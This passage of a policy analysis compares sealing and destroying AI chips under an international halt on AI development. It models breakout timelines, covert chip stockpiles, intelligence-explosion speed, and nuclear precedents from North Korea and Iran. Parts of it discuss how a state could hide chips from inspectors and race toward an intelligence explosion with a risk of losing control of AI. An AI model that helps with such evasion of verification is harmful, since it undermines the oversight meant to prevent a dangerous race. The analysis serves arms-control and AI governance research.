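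The case for sealing chips instead of destroying them is stronger if factories are still making AI chips for permitted buyers. A violator that diverted some of these chips could have the first ones running after two months, as quickly as if it had broken the seals on a stockpile, and the early signs would look like normal trade.

### Responding to unclear signs

Governments will have to decide how seriously to take each ambiguous sign. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns people who design AI verification against planning for the worst case. When a technology could do enormous harm, governments find it hard to dismiss their worst fears. American planners, for example, never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. Uncertainty about a rival can then become harmful in itself.

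Suppose five storage sites each had two unexplained faults a year, such as a failed camera or a power cut, and each fault set off an alarm. If the chance of a real breakout was 5% a year, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Governments that imposed sanctions or prepared an attack after every alarm would soon wreck the agreement.

The opposite view is that AI moves too fast for governments to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes one situation in which this view could be right. He thinks the United States and China might both accept monitoring to avoid surprises, as long as neither expects a small lead to last. But a large enough lead might be decisive and permanent, and the leader would then have little reason to accept monitoring, because warning others would weaken its advantage. A government that believed its rival was close to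 such a lead would not want to spend five months discussing a broken monitoring camera.

States decide partly on political grounds how much doubt to tolerate. Daley recounts that in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

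Governments can resolve most of the doubt about sealed chips by sending inspectors after every alarm, and punishing the owner only if the inspectors confirm a violation or the owner prevents them from checking. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. With the 12-hour access that Scher and colleagues suggest, inspectors could explain a camera fault within a day or two.

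Governments can also decide faster by agreeing in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond, as Daley suggests for limits on training runs. If this cut the decision time from 30 days to seven, detection on day 3 would leave 50 days to act, and detection on day 30 would leave 23. Governments would still be reluctant to destroy a violator's data centres, so the first responses would need to be ones they were likely to carry out.

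The other side could respond by restoring its own sealed chips. If both sides needed 60 days to restore their chips, it would finish later only by the time it took to detect the violation and decide to respond, which would be 10 days if detection took three days and the decision took seven. But responding this way to a false alarm could set off a real race, because the accused government would see its rival breaking seals.

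## How much computing a violator gains in the first two years

A violator that restarts its chips in stages can use the first ones long before the last are ready. The computing it has gained by a given date depends on how many chips have worked and for how long:

computing gained = chip-months × seconds in a month × peak speed × utilisation

A chip-month is one H100-equivalent running for one month, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the reference stockpile, one chip-month provides about 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP.

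### The two schedules compared

In the worked example, the state with sealed chips restarts 200,000 of them a month from the end of month two. The state that destroyed its chips adds 50,000 new ones a month from the end of month six, and so does the first state, since it could order new chips as well.

Between months two and seven, the number of restarted chips climbs steadily from zero to one million. The average over those five months is half a million, which gives 2.5 million chip-months. Each later month adds another million, so from month seven onwards the restarted chips have contributed

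*t* − 4.5 million chip-months

after *t* months. From month six, the new chips have contributed

0.025 × (*t* − 6)² million chip-months

| End of month | Sealed: chip-months | Sealed: FLOP | Destroyed: chip-months | Destroyed: FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 million | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | – |
| 12 | 8.4 million | 8.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 million | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 |
| 24 | 27.6 million | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 8.1 million | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 |

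The ratio falls from about nine to about three because new chips make up a growing share of both totals. The absolute difference still grows by a million chip-months every month. The state that destroyed its chips needs just over 24 months to reach the total the other state had after 12.

These totals assume nobody stops the violator. If other countries shut the project down at the end of month six, the state with sealed chips will already have done 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the state whose chips were destroyed will have done none.

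The example also assumes that the state with sealed chips has room for its new ones. Its old halls are full, so by month 24 it needs another 1.3 gigawatts for 900,000 new chips, while the state whose chips were destroyed can put its new ones in its empty halls. If the state with sealed chips couldn't find the extra power, its two-year total would be 19.5 million chip-months and the ratio would be 2.4.

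The number format changes both totals but not their ratio, provided both states use similar chips. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit arithmetic, while older chips are about twice as fast, according to the forecaster Vladimir Nesov. Rubin chips that match a million H100s at 8-bit would therefore do 16-bit training less than half as fast as those H100s.

### Which assumptions matter most

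The table shows the totals after 12 months when one part of the example changes at a time. The row for failed chips leaves out the extra time for repairs.

| Change | Sealed: million chip-months | Destroyed: million chip-months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| First sealed chips run after 4 months | 6.4 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 30% of sealed chips fail | 6.7 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Sealed chips restart at 100,000 a month | 5.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
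| New chips arrive at 25,000 a month | 8.0 | 0.45 | 18 |
| New chips arrive at 100,000 a month | 9.3 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| New chips arrive after 2 months, at 100,000 a month | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| New chips arrive after 18 months | 7.5 | 0 | – |

Whether chip factories are still making AI chips matters most. If they are (second-last row), a state that destroyed its stockpile gets 40% as much computing in the first year as one that sealed its chips. If the factories have shut, the state that destroyed its stockpile gets nothing in the first year and only 0.9 million chip-months by month 24, compared with 20.4 million for the state that sealed its chips. Doubling the restart delay or halving the restart rate has a much smaller effect.

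Destroying the network equipment could matter nearly as much as destroying the factories, at least for a single large training run. If the sealed chips had to train in separate groups of 128, the 5.7-fold penalty estimated earlier would reduce their 7.5 million chip-months in the first year to the equivalent of 1.3 million, though the real penalty could be smaller.

### Undeclared chips

If the violator also has 50,000 undeclared chips, all running from the first day, they add 0.6 million chip-months in a year. That is two-thirds as much as the rebuilding state gets from its new chips. For the first six months, the rebuilding state has only the undeclared chips.

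Fifty thousand H100-equivalents is near the low end of what the planners think China could divert. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes their estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the planners, gives the median as roughly 0.5%. With a world stock of about 45 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% is 45,000 and 0.5% is 225,000.

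Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The Chinese government may know where those chips are, but foreign inspectors relying on official sales records would miss them.

| Undeclared chips | Sealed / destroyed after 12 months (million chip-months) | Ratio | Sealed / destroyed after 24 months (million chip-months) | Ratio |
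|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 / 0.9 | 9.3 | 27.6 / 8.1 | 3.4 |
| 50,000 | 9.0 / 1.5 | 6.0 | 28.8 / 9.3 | 3.1 |
| 225,000 | 11.1 / 3.6 | 3.1 | 33.0 / 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 660,000 | 16.3 / 8.8 | 1.9 | 43.4 / 23.9 | 1.8 |

If the rebuilding state has 225,000 undeclared chips, they provide three times as much computing in the first year as its new chips do. Destroying the declared stockpile still denies the state the same 7.5 million chip-months, but that is a smaller share of the total.

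The planners' median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that the project is detected. The estimate assumes a deal in 2029, when the world would have far more chips, so declared stockpiles would probably be larger too. The planners had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one planner estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act.

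Undeclared chips could also have been working for years before the open breakout. Over five years, 50,000 of them would provide three million chip-months, or about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The rebuilding state needs 17 months to get that much computing from its new chips.

### Comparison with real training runs

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. After a year, the state with sealed chips has done enough computing for about 8,800 runs of that size, and the rebuilding state has done enough for about 950. Each state passes the limit within a week of starting its first chips.

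The largest known training runs would be harder to match. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some leading models needed much less computing. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training.

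Nesov thought Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶. He guessed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next large model, whose training it has postponed to January 2027.

If a violator put every chip into a single run as soon as that chip worked, the run would reach each size below after the time listed. This would take longer if the violator also used some chips for experiments.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Example | Sealed in place | Destroyed | Gap |
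|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | 2.1 months | 6.2 months | 4.1 months |
| 10²⁶ | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 3.0 months | 8.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 4.2 months | 10.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra | 5.1 months | 12.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model | 5.8 months | 13.6 months | 7.8 months |

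For any run in this range, the gap is

4 + √(10*F*) months

where *F* is the size of the run in millions of chip-months. The four months are again the difference between the two starting dates. A violator that needs only a small run therefore loses little more than four months by having destroyed its chips.

The gap is over a year for much larger training runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. The state with sealed chips could do that much computing in 19 months, while the rebuilding state would need almost three years.

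A developer would rarely spend two years on a single training run, because it could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI uses how quickly chips and algorithms improve to estimate how long a run can usefully last. An agreement that slowed both kinds of progress would make long runs more attractive to a violator.

### Why equal computing does not mean equal capability

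A violator would rarely start from nothing. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, so the models' weights would survive the halt. The violator could skip the first stage of training by taking a strong existing model and improving it with reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this second stage. A rule based only on the first stage would not account for those gains.

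Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed. The Claude models in McCandlish's statement used less than a fifth as much computing as Grok 4, released in 2025. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

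backslashN saw the figures as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A would publish new algorithms on the assumption that nobody outside the monitored data centres has enough chips to use them. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a dangerous model, 50,000 undeclared chips could train one in about two months.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. For illustration, he supposed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that new methods are about three times as efficient, so a developer would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. In the worked example, the state with sealed chips would then finish about three weeks sooner and the rebuilding state about six weeks sooner, shrinking the gap between them from 5.7 months to 5.0. Saved weights and better algorithms therefore make destruction somewhat less effective at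 delaying a given model.

The effect could reverse for methods that work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If many discoveries are like this, the state with more chips gets more out of the same published research.

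The agreement's rules on research would also affect how much a covert project learned. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all progress in capabilities if companies published their algorithms and training code. With very strict secrecy, the figure would be 7%, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about the safety of the work.

AI that helps with research is harder to include in the calculation. A violator could run many copies of a model to write code and design experiments, and each chip can support more of this work as models come to need less computing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents worldwide in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

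There is no public figure for how much these agents would speed up a violator's research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how much of the company's research is done by AI. The evaluation group METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the group found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

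### The effect on an intelligence explosion

If the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb (five times the speed for ten times the computing power) also holds for smaller increases, the speed of an intelligence explosion is proportional to

*N*⁰·⁷

where *N* is the number of working chips. At month 12, the state with sealed chips has 1.3 million running and the rebuilding state has 300,000, so the first would move about 2.8 times as fast. By month 24 the figures are 1.9 million and 900,000, and it would move about 1.7 times as fast.

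Suppose an intelligence explosion would take 12 months with a constant one million chips, and both states begin as soon as their first chips are running. If we add up each month's progress, the state with sealed chips would finish around month 15 and the rebuilding state around month 26.

The gap of about 11 months doesn't depend much on the rule of thumb. It would be just under 10 months if tenfold computing made the explosion only three times faster, and about 13 months if it made the explosion ten times faster. The assumption that one million chips would take 12 months to complete the explosion matters more. If they could do it in three months, the two states would finish around months 7 and 15.

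All of this assumes that an intelligence explosion is possible with either number of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automated research could improve AI quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a later article, Davidson finds that algorithms that need a large scale weaken this argument, though probably only slightly, and calls on AI companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

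Forethought also considers that a shortage of computing power might prevent an intelligence explosion. In that case, a large stock of chips could make one possible, and the rule of thumb would badly understate the danger of keeping them. A state that had to rebuild its stock would eventually have the same number of chips, but other countries would have many more months to stop it.

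## What changes when breakouts are repeated

A long agreement could break down more than once. A government might restart its chips, accept a settlement that put them back under seal, and break out again a few years later. The closest real cases are North Korea and Iran, which have both stopped and restarted nuclear work, and have both stored some equipment and destroyed other parts.

### Yongbyon

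North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon can make six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor under IAEA monitoring in exchange for energy aid, including two modern power reactors. It also agreed to seal its reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, and to store its existing fuel rods safely, according to NTI.

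The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, US officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and shipments of fuel oil stopped soon afterwards. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that North Korea announced the end of the freeze on 12 December, started cutting seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. (A press release from the IAEA (2002) dates the cut seals to 21 December.)

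North Korea announced on 6 February 2003 that the reactor was running, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2012). The restart therefore took about eight weeks, close to the 60 days assumed for chips sealed in place. It may have taken slightly longer, since satellite photographs did not confirm activity until March.

The stored fuel was more dangerous than the reactor. North Korean officials claimed to have reprocessed all 8,000 rods between January and June 2003, which would have yielded 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The reactor would have taken four or five years to make that much.

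North Korea shut the reactor down again in July 2007 and agreed to disable it. World Nuclear News reported that the chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, wanted the disablement to make a restart take at least a year. But *Hecker on Disablement* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) lists 12 agreed steps, many of which involved removing equipment and storing it. At least one country also wanted North Korea to stop maintaining the site. USIP thought a commitment to stop maintenance would be important after the rapid restart in 2003.

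The nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited in February 2008. In a report published with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), he estimated that a restart would take 6 to 18 months, depending on how many of the steps North Korea completed. That June, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television.

The deal collapsed in April 2009. North Korea said it would restart the Yongbyon site, and the inspectors left. North Korea said it had reprocessed its remaining fuel rods by the end of August, but the reactor stayed off. In early April 2013, it again said it would restart the reactor. Satellite images showed steam rising from the generator building on 31 August, according to 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013), and hot water flowing into the river on 19 September, according to 38 North's *More Evidence That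 North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013).

This second restart took about five months from the 2013 announcement, three months longer than the first. Demolishing the tower probably accounts for only part of the difference, because engineers never rebuilt it. They connected the reactor to a new pump-house and cooled it with river water. Dominguez and Smart report in *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA* that the reactor stopped again in December 2018 and showed signs of running from July 2021.

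The freeze had a much larger effect on two bigger reactors that North Korea had not finished building in 1994. The CIA estimated that together they could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. By 2008, Hecker thought the reactors could not be salvaged. However, North Korea had found another route to a bomb through uranium enrichment. In November 2010, it showed Hecker a new enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Its size and sophistication surprised many analysts.

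### Iran's centrifuges and the Arak reactor

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran moved about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage at its Natanz site. It left about 1,000 installed at Fordow, an underground plant, but stopped enriching uranium there. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. On 5 November 2019, Iran announced that it would resume enrichment at Fordow, and four days later it was feeding uranium into the centrifuges there.

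Installing more centrifuges took longer. On 2 December 2020, Iran told the IAEA that it would install three more groups of an advanced model at Natanz. Iran had put about 1,000 centrifuges of this model in storage under the agreement, and the machines for the new groups probably came from there. The first group, with 174 machines, started enriching uranium on 30 January 2021.

Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. In January 2016, it removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. The reactor still wasn't running when Israel bombed it in June 2025. Some of that delay came from Iran's agreement to rebuild the reactor to a safer design. In 2019, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had secretly bought a duplicate set of tubes for the vessel. Inspectors didn't know about the spares when they watched Iran ruin the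 original.

| Site | State of the equipment | Time from announcement to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow, 2019 | Centrifuges still installed | 4 days |
| Yongbyon, 2002–03 | Reactor frozen for eight years | About 8 weeks |
| Natanz, 2020–21 | Centrifuges probably from storage | About 2 months |
| Yongbyon, 2013 | Parts removed, cooling tower destroyed | About 5 months |
| Arak | Core vessel filled with concrete | Not running after nine years |

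These times may understate the full breakout times, because engineers could have started work before the announcements.

### How chips differ from reactors and centrifuges

The cooling tower at Yongbyon is comparable to a data centre's cooling plant, which a determined government can replace in months. Destroying the chips themselves should cause a longer delay. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make AI chips, and none makes every part of the most advanced ones alone.

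Age also matters more for chips than for plutonium. Yongbyon's plutonium was as useful in 2013 as in 1986, but a sealed chip falls behind if other countries keep making better ones. A violator can also restart a chip stockpile in stages and benefit before all of it is running.

The results of a violation would be harder to reverse than in the nuclear case. A settlement could in theory require North Korea to hand over its plutonium, and inspectors could weigh it. But a trained AI model is a file, so nobody could prove that a government had deleted every copy. A state that sealed its chips again after a year would probably keep the models it had trained, and could use them to speed up its next breakout.

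### Two violations with numbers

Suppose a state breaks out, accepts a settlement after 12 months, complies for three years and then breaks out again for 12 months. The first breakout follows the schedules in the worked example, giving the state 8.4 million chip-months if it had sealed its million chips and 0.9 million if it had destroyed them.

By then, the state that sealed its chips has 1.3 million, including 300,000 new ones, while the state that destroyed its chips has only 300,000 new ones. Under the settlement, the first state again seals all its chips and the second again destroys all its own.

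Both states are better prepared for the second breakout. Assume that sealed chips now start running after one month instead of two, with 300,000 coming online each month instead of 200,000. New chips arrive after four months instead of six, at 75,000 a month instead of 50,000, because the violator has kept its designs, suppliers and packaging lines.

The 1.3 million sealed chips take 4.3 months to restart and then run for the remaining 6.7 months, which gives

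½ × 1.3 × 4.3 + 1.3 × 6.7 = 11.5 million chip-months

New chips give either state another

½ × 0.075 × 8² = 2.4 million chip-months

| Rule for the chips | First breakout (million chip-months) | Second breakout (million chip-months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal them both times | 8.4 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| Destroy them both times | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Seal them at first, destroy them after a violation | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

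In the second breakout, the state with sealed chips gets 5.8 times as much computing as the rebuilding state, down from 9.3 times in the first. But the absolute difference in computing grows from 7.5 to 11.5 million chip-months. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the state with sealed chips 3.5 months, down from 5.1 in the first breakout, and the rebuilding state nine months, down from 12.2.

The effect of practice on breakout speed is a guess, and Yongbyon gives little support for a speedup, since its 2013 restart was slower than its 2003 restart. If neither state got faster, the second breakout would give 9.7 million chip-months to the state with sealed chips and 0.9 million to the state whose chips were destroyed. Even then, the sealed stockpile would be larger than it was before the first breakout, because the violator had added new chips to it. A settlement could at least remove the new chips.

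The violator could also gain computing power in the three years between the breakouts. If the inspectors had to leave during the first one, it could hide some chips before they returned. Hiding 5% would mean 65,000 chips for the state that had sealed its stockpile and 15,000 for the state that had destroyed it. Over three years, the hidden chips would add 2.3 million chip-months for the first state and 0.5 million for the second. The first figure is almost as much as the rebuilding state gets from its entire second breakout.

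Monitoring may never fully recover after a breakout. The IAEA had no access to the Yongbyon reactor after April 2009 and had to judge the 2013 restart mainly from satellite images. DW's *N Korea reactor may be operational* (2014) reported that the agency found signs consistent with operation but would not say that the reactor was fully operational. Similarly, satellite images could show that the cooling equipment at a large data centre was running, but not how many chips had left the building.

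### A rule that destroys chips after a violation

Sealing the chips at first and destroying them after a violation would let an honest government keep its hardware. It would also make a failed breakout more expensive. A state gains from breaking out if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. If the settlement only puts the chips back under seal, *L* may be close to zero apart from sanctions, and even a small chance of success could justify an attempt.

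A rule that a government loses its chips after breaking out would do more to weaken its next breakout than to deter its first. For example, a government that values a lead in AI at $1 trillion and would lose chips worth $40 billion would still gain from breaking out if its chance of success was above about 4%.

It would also be hard to enforce. After a year, the violator has 1.3 million chips running, and other states can destroy them only with its consent or through a successful attack. Those states might settle for new seals because those are easier to get.

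### Using a restart as a bargaining threat

North Korea repeatedly used the threat of a restart. During the visit in February 2008, its officials told the Americans, "We are adjusting the speed of disablement to the speed of the five parties." On 26 August it threatened to restore the site unless Washington removed the country from a list of state sponsors of terrorism (Crail, *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*). In September it said it was preparing to restart the reactor. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and North Korea agreed to resume disabling the site (PBS News Hour, *N. Korea to Resume Dismantling Nuclear Plant*, 2008). Six months later, it expelled the inspectors.

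North Korea also had a legitimate complaint. The other countries had promised aid worth a million tons of fuel oil, and according to the Senate committee's staff report, deliveries were late. The ability to restart gave North Korea some protection against partners who didn't keep their side of the deal. A country that sealed its chips in return for trade concessions or access to foreign AI services would want similar protection.

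The owner of a million sealed chips could make the same kind of threat, and could repeat it after getting what it asked for. A state that had destroyed its chips could only threaten to rebuild, and its rivals would have six months to test whether it would follow through.

Other governments could reduce this problem by trading concessions for destruction in stages. If a state with a million chips had to destroy 100,000 for each concession, it could make the trade at most ten times, and its threat would be half as large after five. The state would still be protected if the concessions stopped early, because it could keep its remaining chips.

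### Reserves as an answer to cheating

A rival may decide not to break the agreement for a short lead if an honest government can respond by restarting its own sealed chips.

The size of that lead depends on both reserves. The table applies the restart and rebuild schedules from the worked example to both sides, and assumes the other side takes 10 days to detect the violation and respond.

| Sealed reserves | Violator after 12 months (million chip-months) | Other side (million chip-months) |
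|---|---|---|
| One million each | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Violator one million, other side 100,000 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Violator 100,000, other side one million | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 100,000 each | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the violator and the other side have equal reserves and the other side responds quickly, the violator is only 5% ahead. If the other side takes 60 days to respond, it has 5.9 million chip-months at the end of the year and the violator is 42% ahead.

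If reserves are unequal, the country with more chips can deter the other but has less to fear from its response. Plan A's cold storage would create this imbalance, with ten times as many American chips as Chinese ones. The country with the smaller reserve would have a reason to hide chips or prepare an attack on its rival's storage sites.

Even equal reserves could be unstable if they were easy to attack. If a million chips sat at five known sites, a country might destroy its rival's reserve at the start of a breakout while keeping its own. Each side might therefore want to strike first in a crisis. Spreading the chips across more sites would make a surprise attack harder, but inspectors would have more places to watch.

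If deterrence fails, large reserves make the race much faster. With a million chips each, the two sides together do 16.4 million chip-months of forbidden computing in the first year, compared with 1.7 million if they had destroyed their reserves. A government mainly worried about a rival's victory might accept this, but keeping reserves makes little sense for a government that fears losing control of AI whoever wins.

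Smaller equal reserves would reduce the danger without giving up the ability to respond. If each reserve held 100,000 chips, the combined total would be 3.6 million chip-months. Each reserve would be larger than a covert project of 50,000 chips but less than half the size of one with 225,000.

### A 50% chance of breakdown in ten years

How much this matters depends on how likely the agreement is to fail. One Plan A planner estimates about a 50% chance that it will collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. *Deal Decline*, a supplement from the AI Futures Project, covers the subject. A co-author considers breakdown a bigger risk than a covert project, and a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown.

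The 50% figure is a judgment, but the history of arms control makes it plausible. North Korea's first freeze lasted eight years, and its second lasted less than two. Iran began exceeding its limits three and a half years after they took effect. Treaties between the United States and Russia have lasted longer, with 31 years for the treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles and 15 for New START.

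These few well-known cases are not a representative sample. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. According to Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026), the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms control treaties over the past 20 years. An AI agreement would need independent verification, which governments have lately been abandoning.

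A 50% chance of a breakdown over ten years equals a constant risk of 6.7% a year. If governments restored the agreement after each breakdown and the risk stayed the same, the chance of two or more breakdowns in 20 years would be 40%. It would then make sense to plan for repeated breakouts from the start.

The same figure affects whether destroying the chips is worth the cost. Let *q* be the chance of a breakdown and *V* the value the stored chips would have if the agreement ended peacefully. In a breakdown, *H* is the extra harm from a faster race and *R* is the benefit of having a reserve to answer a cheating rival. Destroying the chips is the better choice if

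*q* × (*H* − *R*) > (1 − *q*) × *V*

| Chance of breakdown in 10 years | At least one in 20 years | Two or more in 20 years | How large *H* − *R* must be to justify destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 2% | More than 9 × *V* |
| 25% | 44% | 11% | More than 3 × *V* |
| 50% | 75% | 40% | More than *V* |
| 75% | 94% | 76% | More than ⅓ × *V* |

For the reference stockpile, *V* is at most the $30 billion to $40 billion that the chips cost new, and it falls as they age. At a 50% risk, destroying the chips would be worthwhile if it prevented more net harm than that. At 10%, it would have to prevent $270 billion to $360 billion. Both sums are tiny compared with the catastrophe that supporters of a halt fear, so anyone who shares that fear would not keep the chips just to save money, even if the agreement looked fairly secure.

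The harder question is whether *H* is larger than *R*. A government that expects a rival to cheat with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips may think its own reserve would do more good than harm. If so, no value of *q* justifies destroying the reserve, and a higher risk of breakdown strengthens the case for keeping it. A government that fears any fast race will draw the opposite conclusion from the same 50%.

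The choice between sealing and destroying chips also affects the risk of a breakdown. Sealed chips could raise it by tempting their owners and frightening everyone else, or lower it if governments feel safer staying in an agreement they could leave without serious harm. Regular contact might help in either case. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant touch, much as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War, rather than two governments signing a treaty and going home. Officials who speak every day would have a better chance of settling a dispute over late payments or a broken camera before anyone cut the seals.
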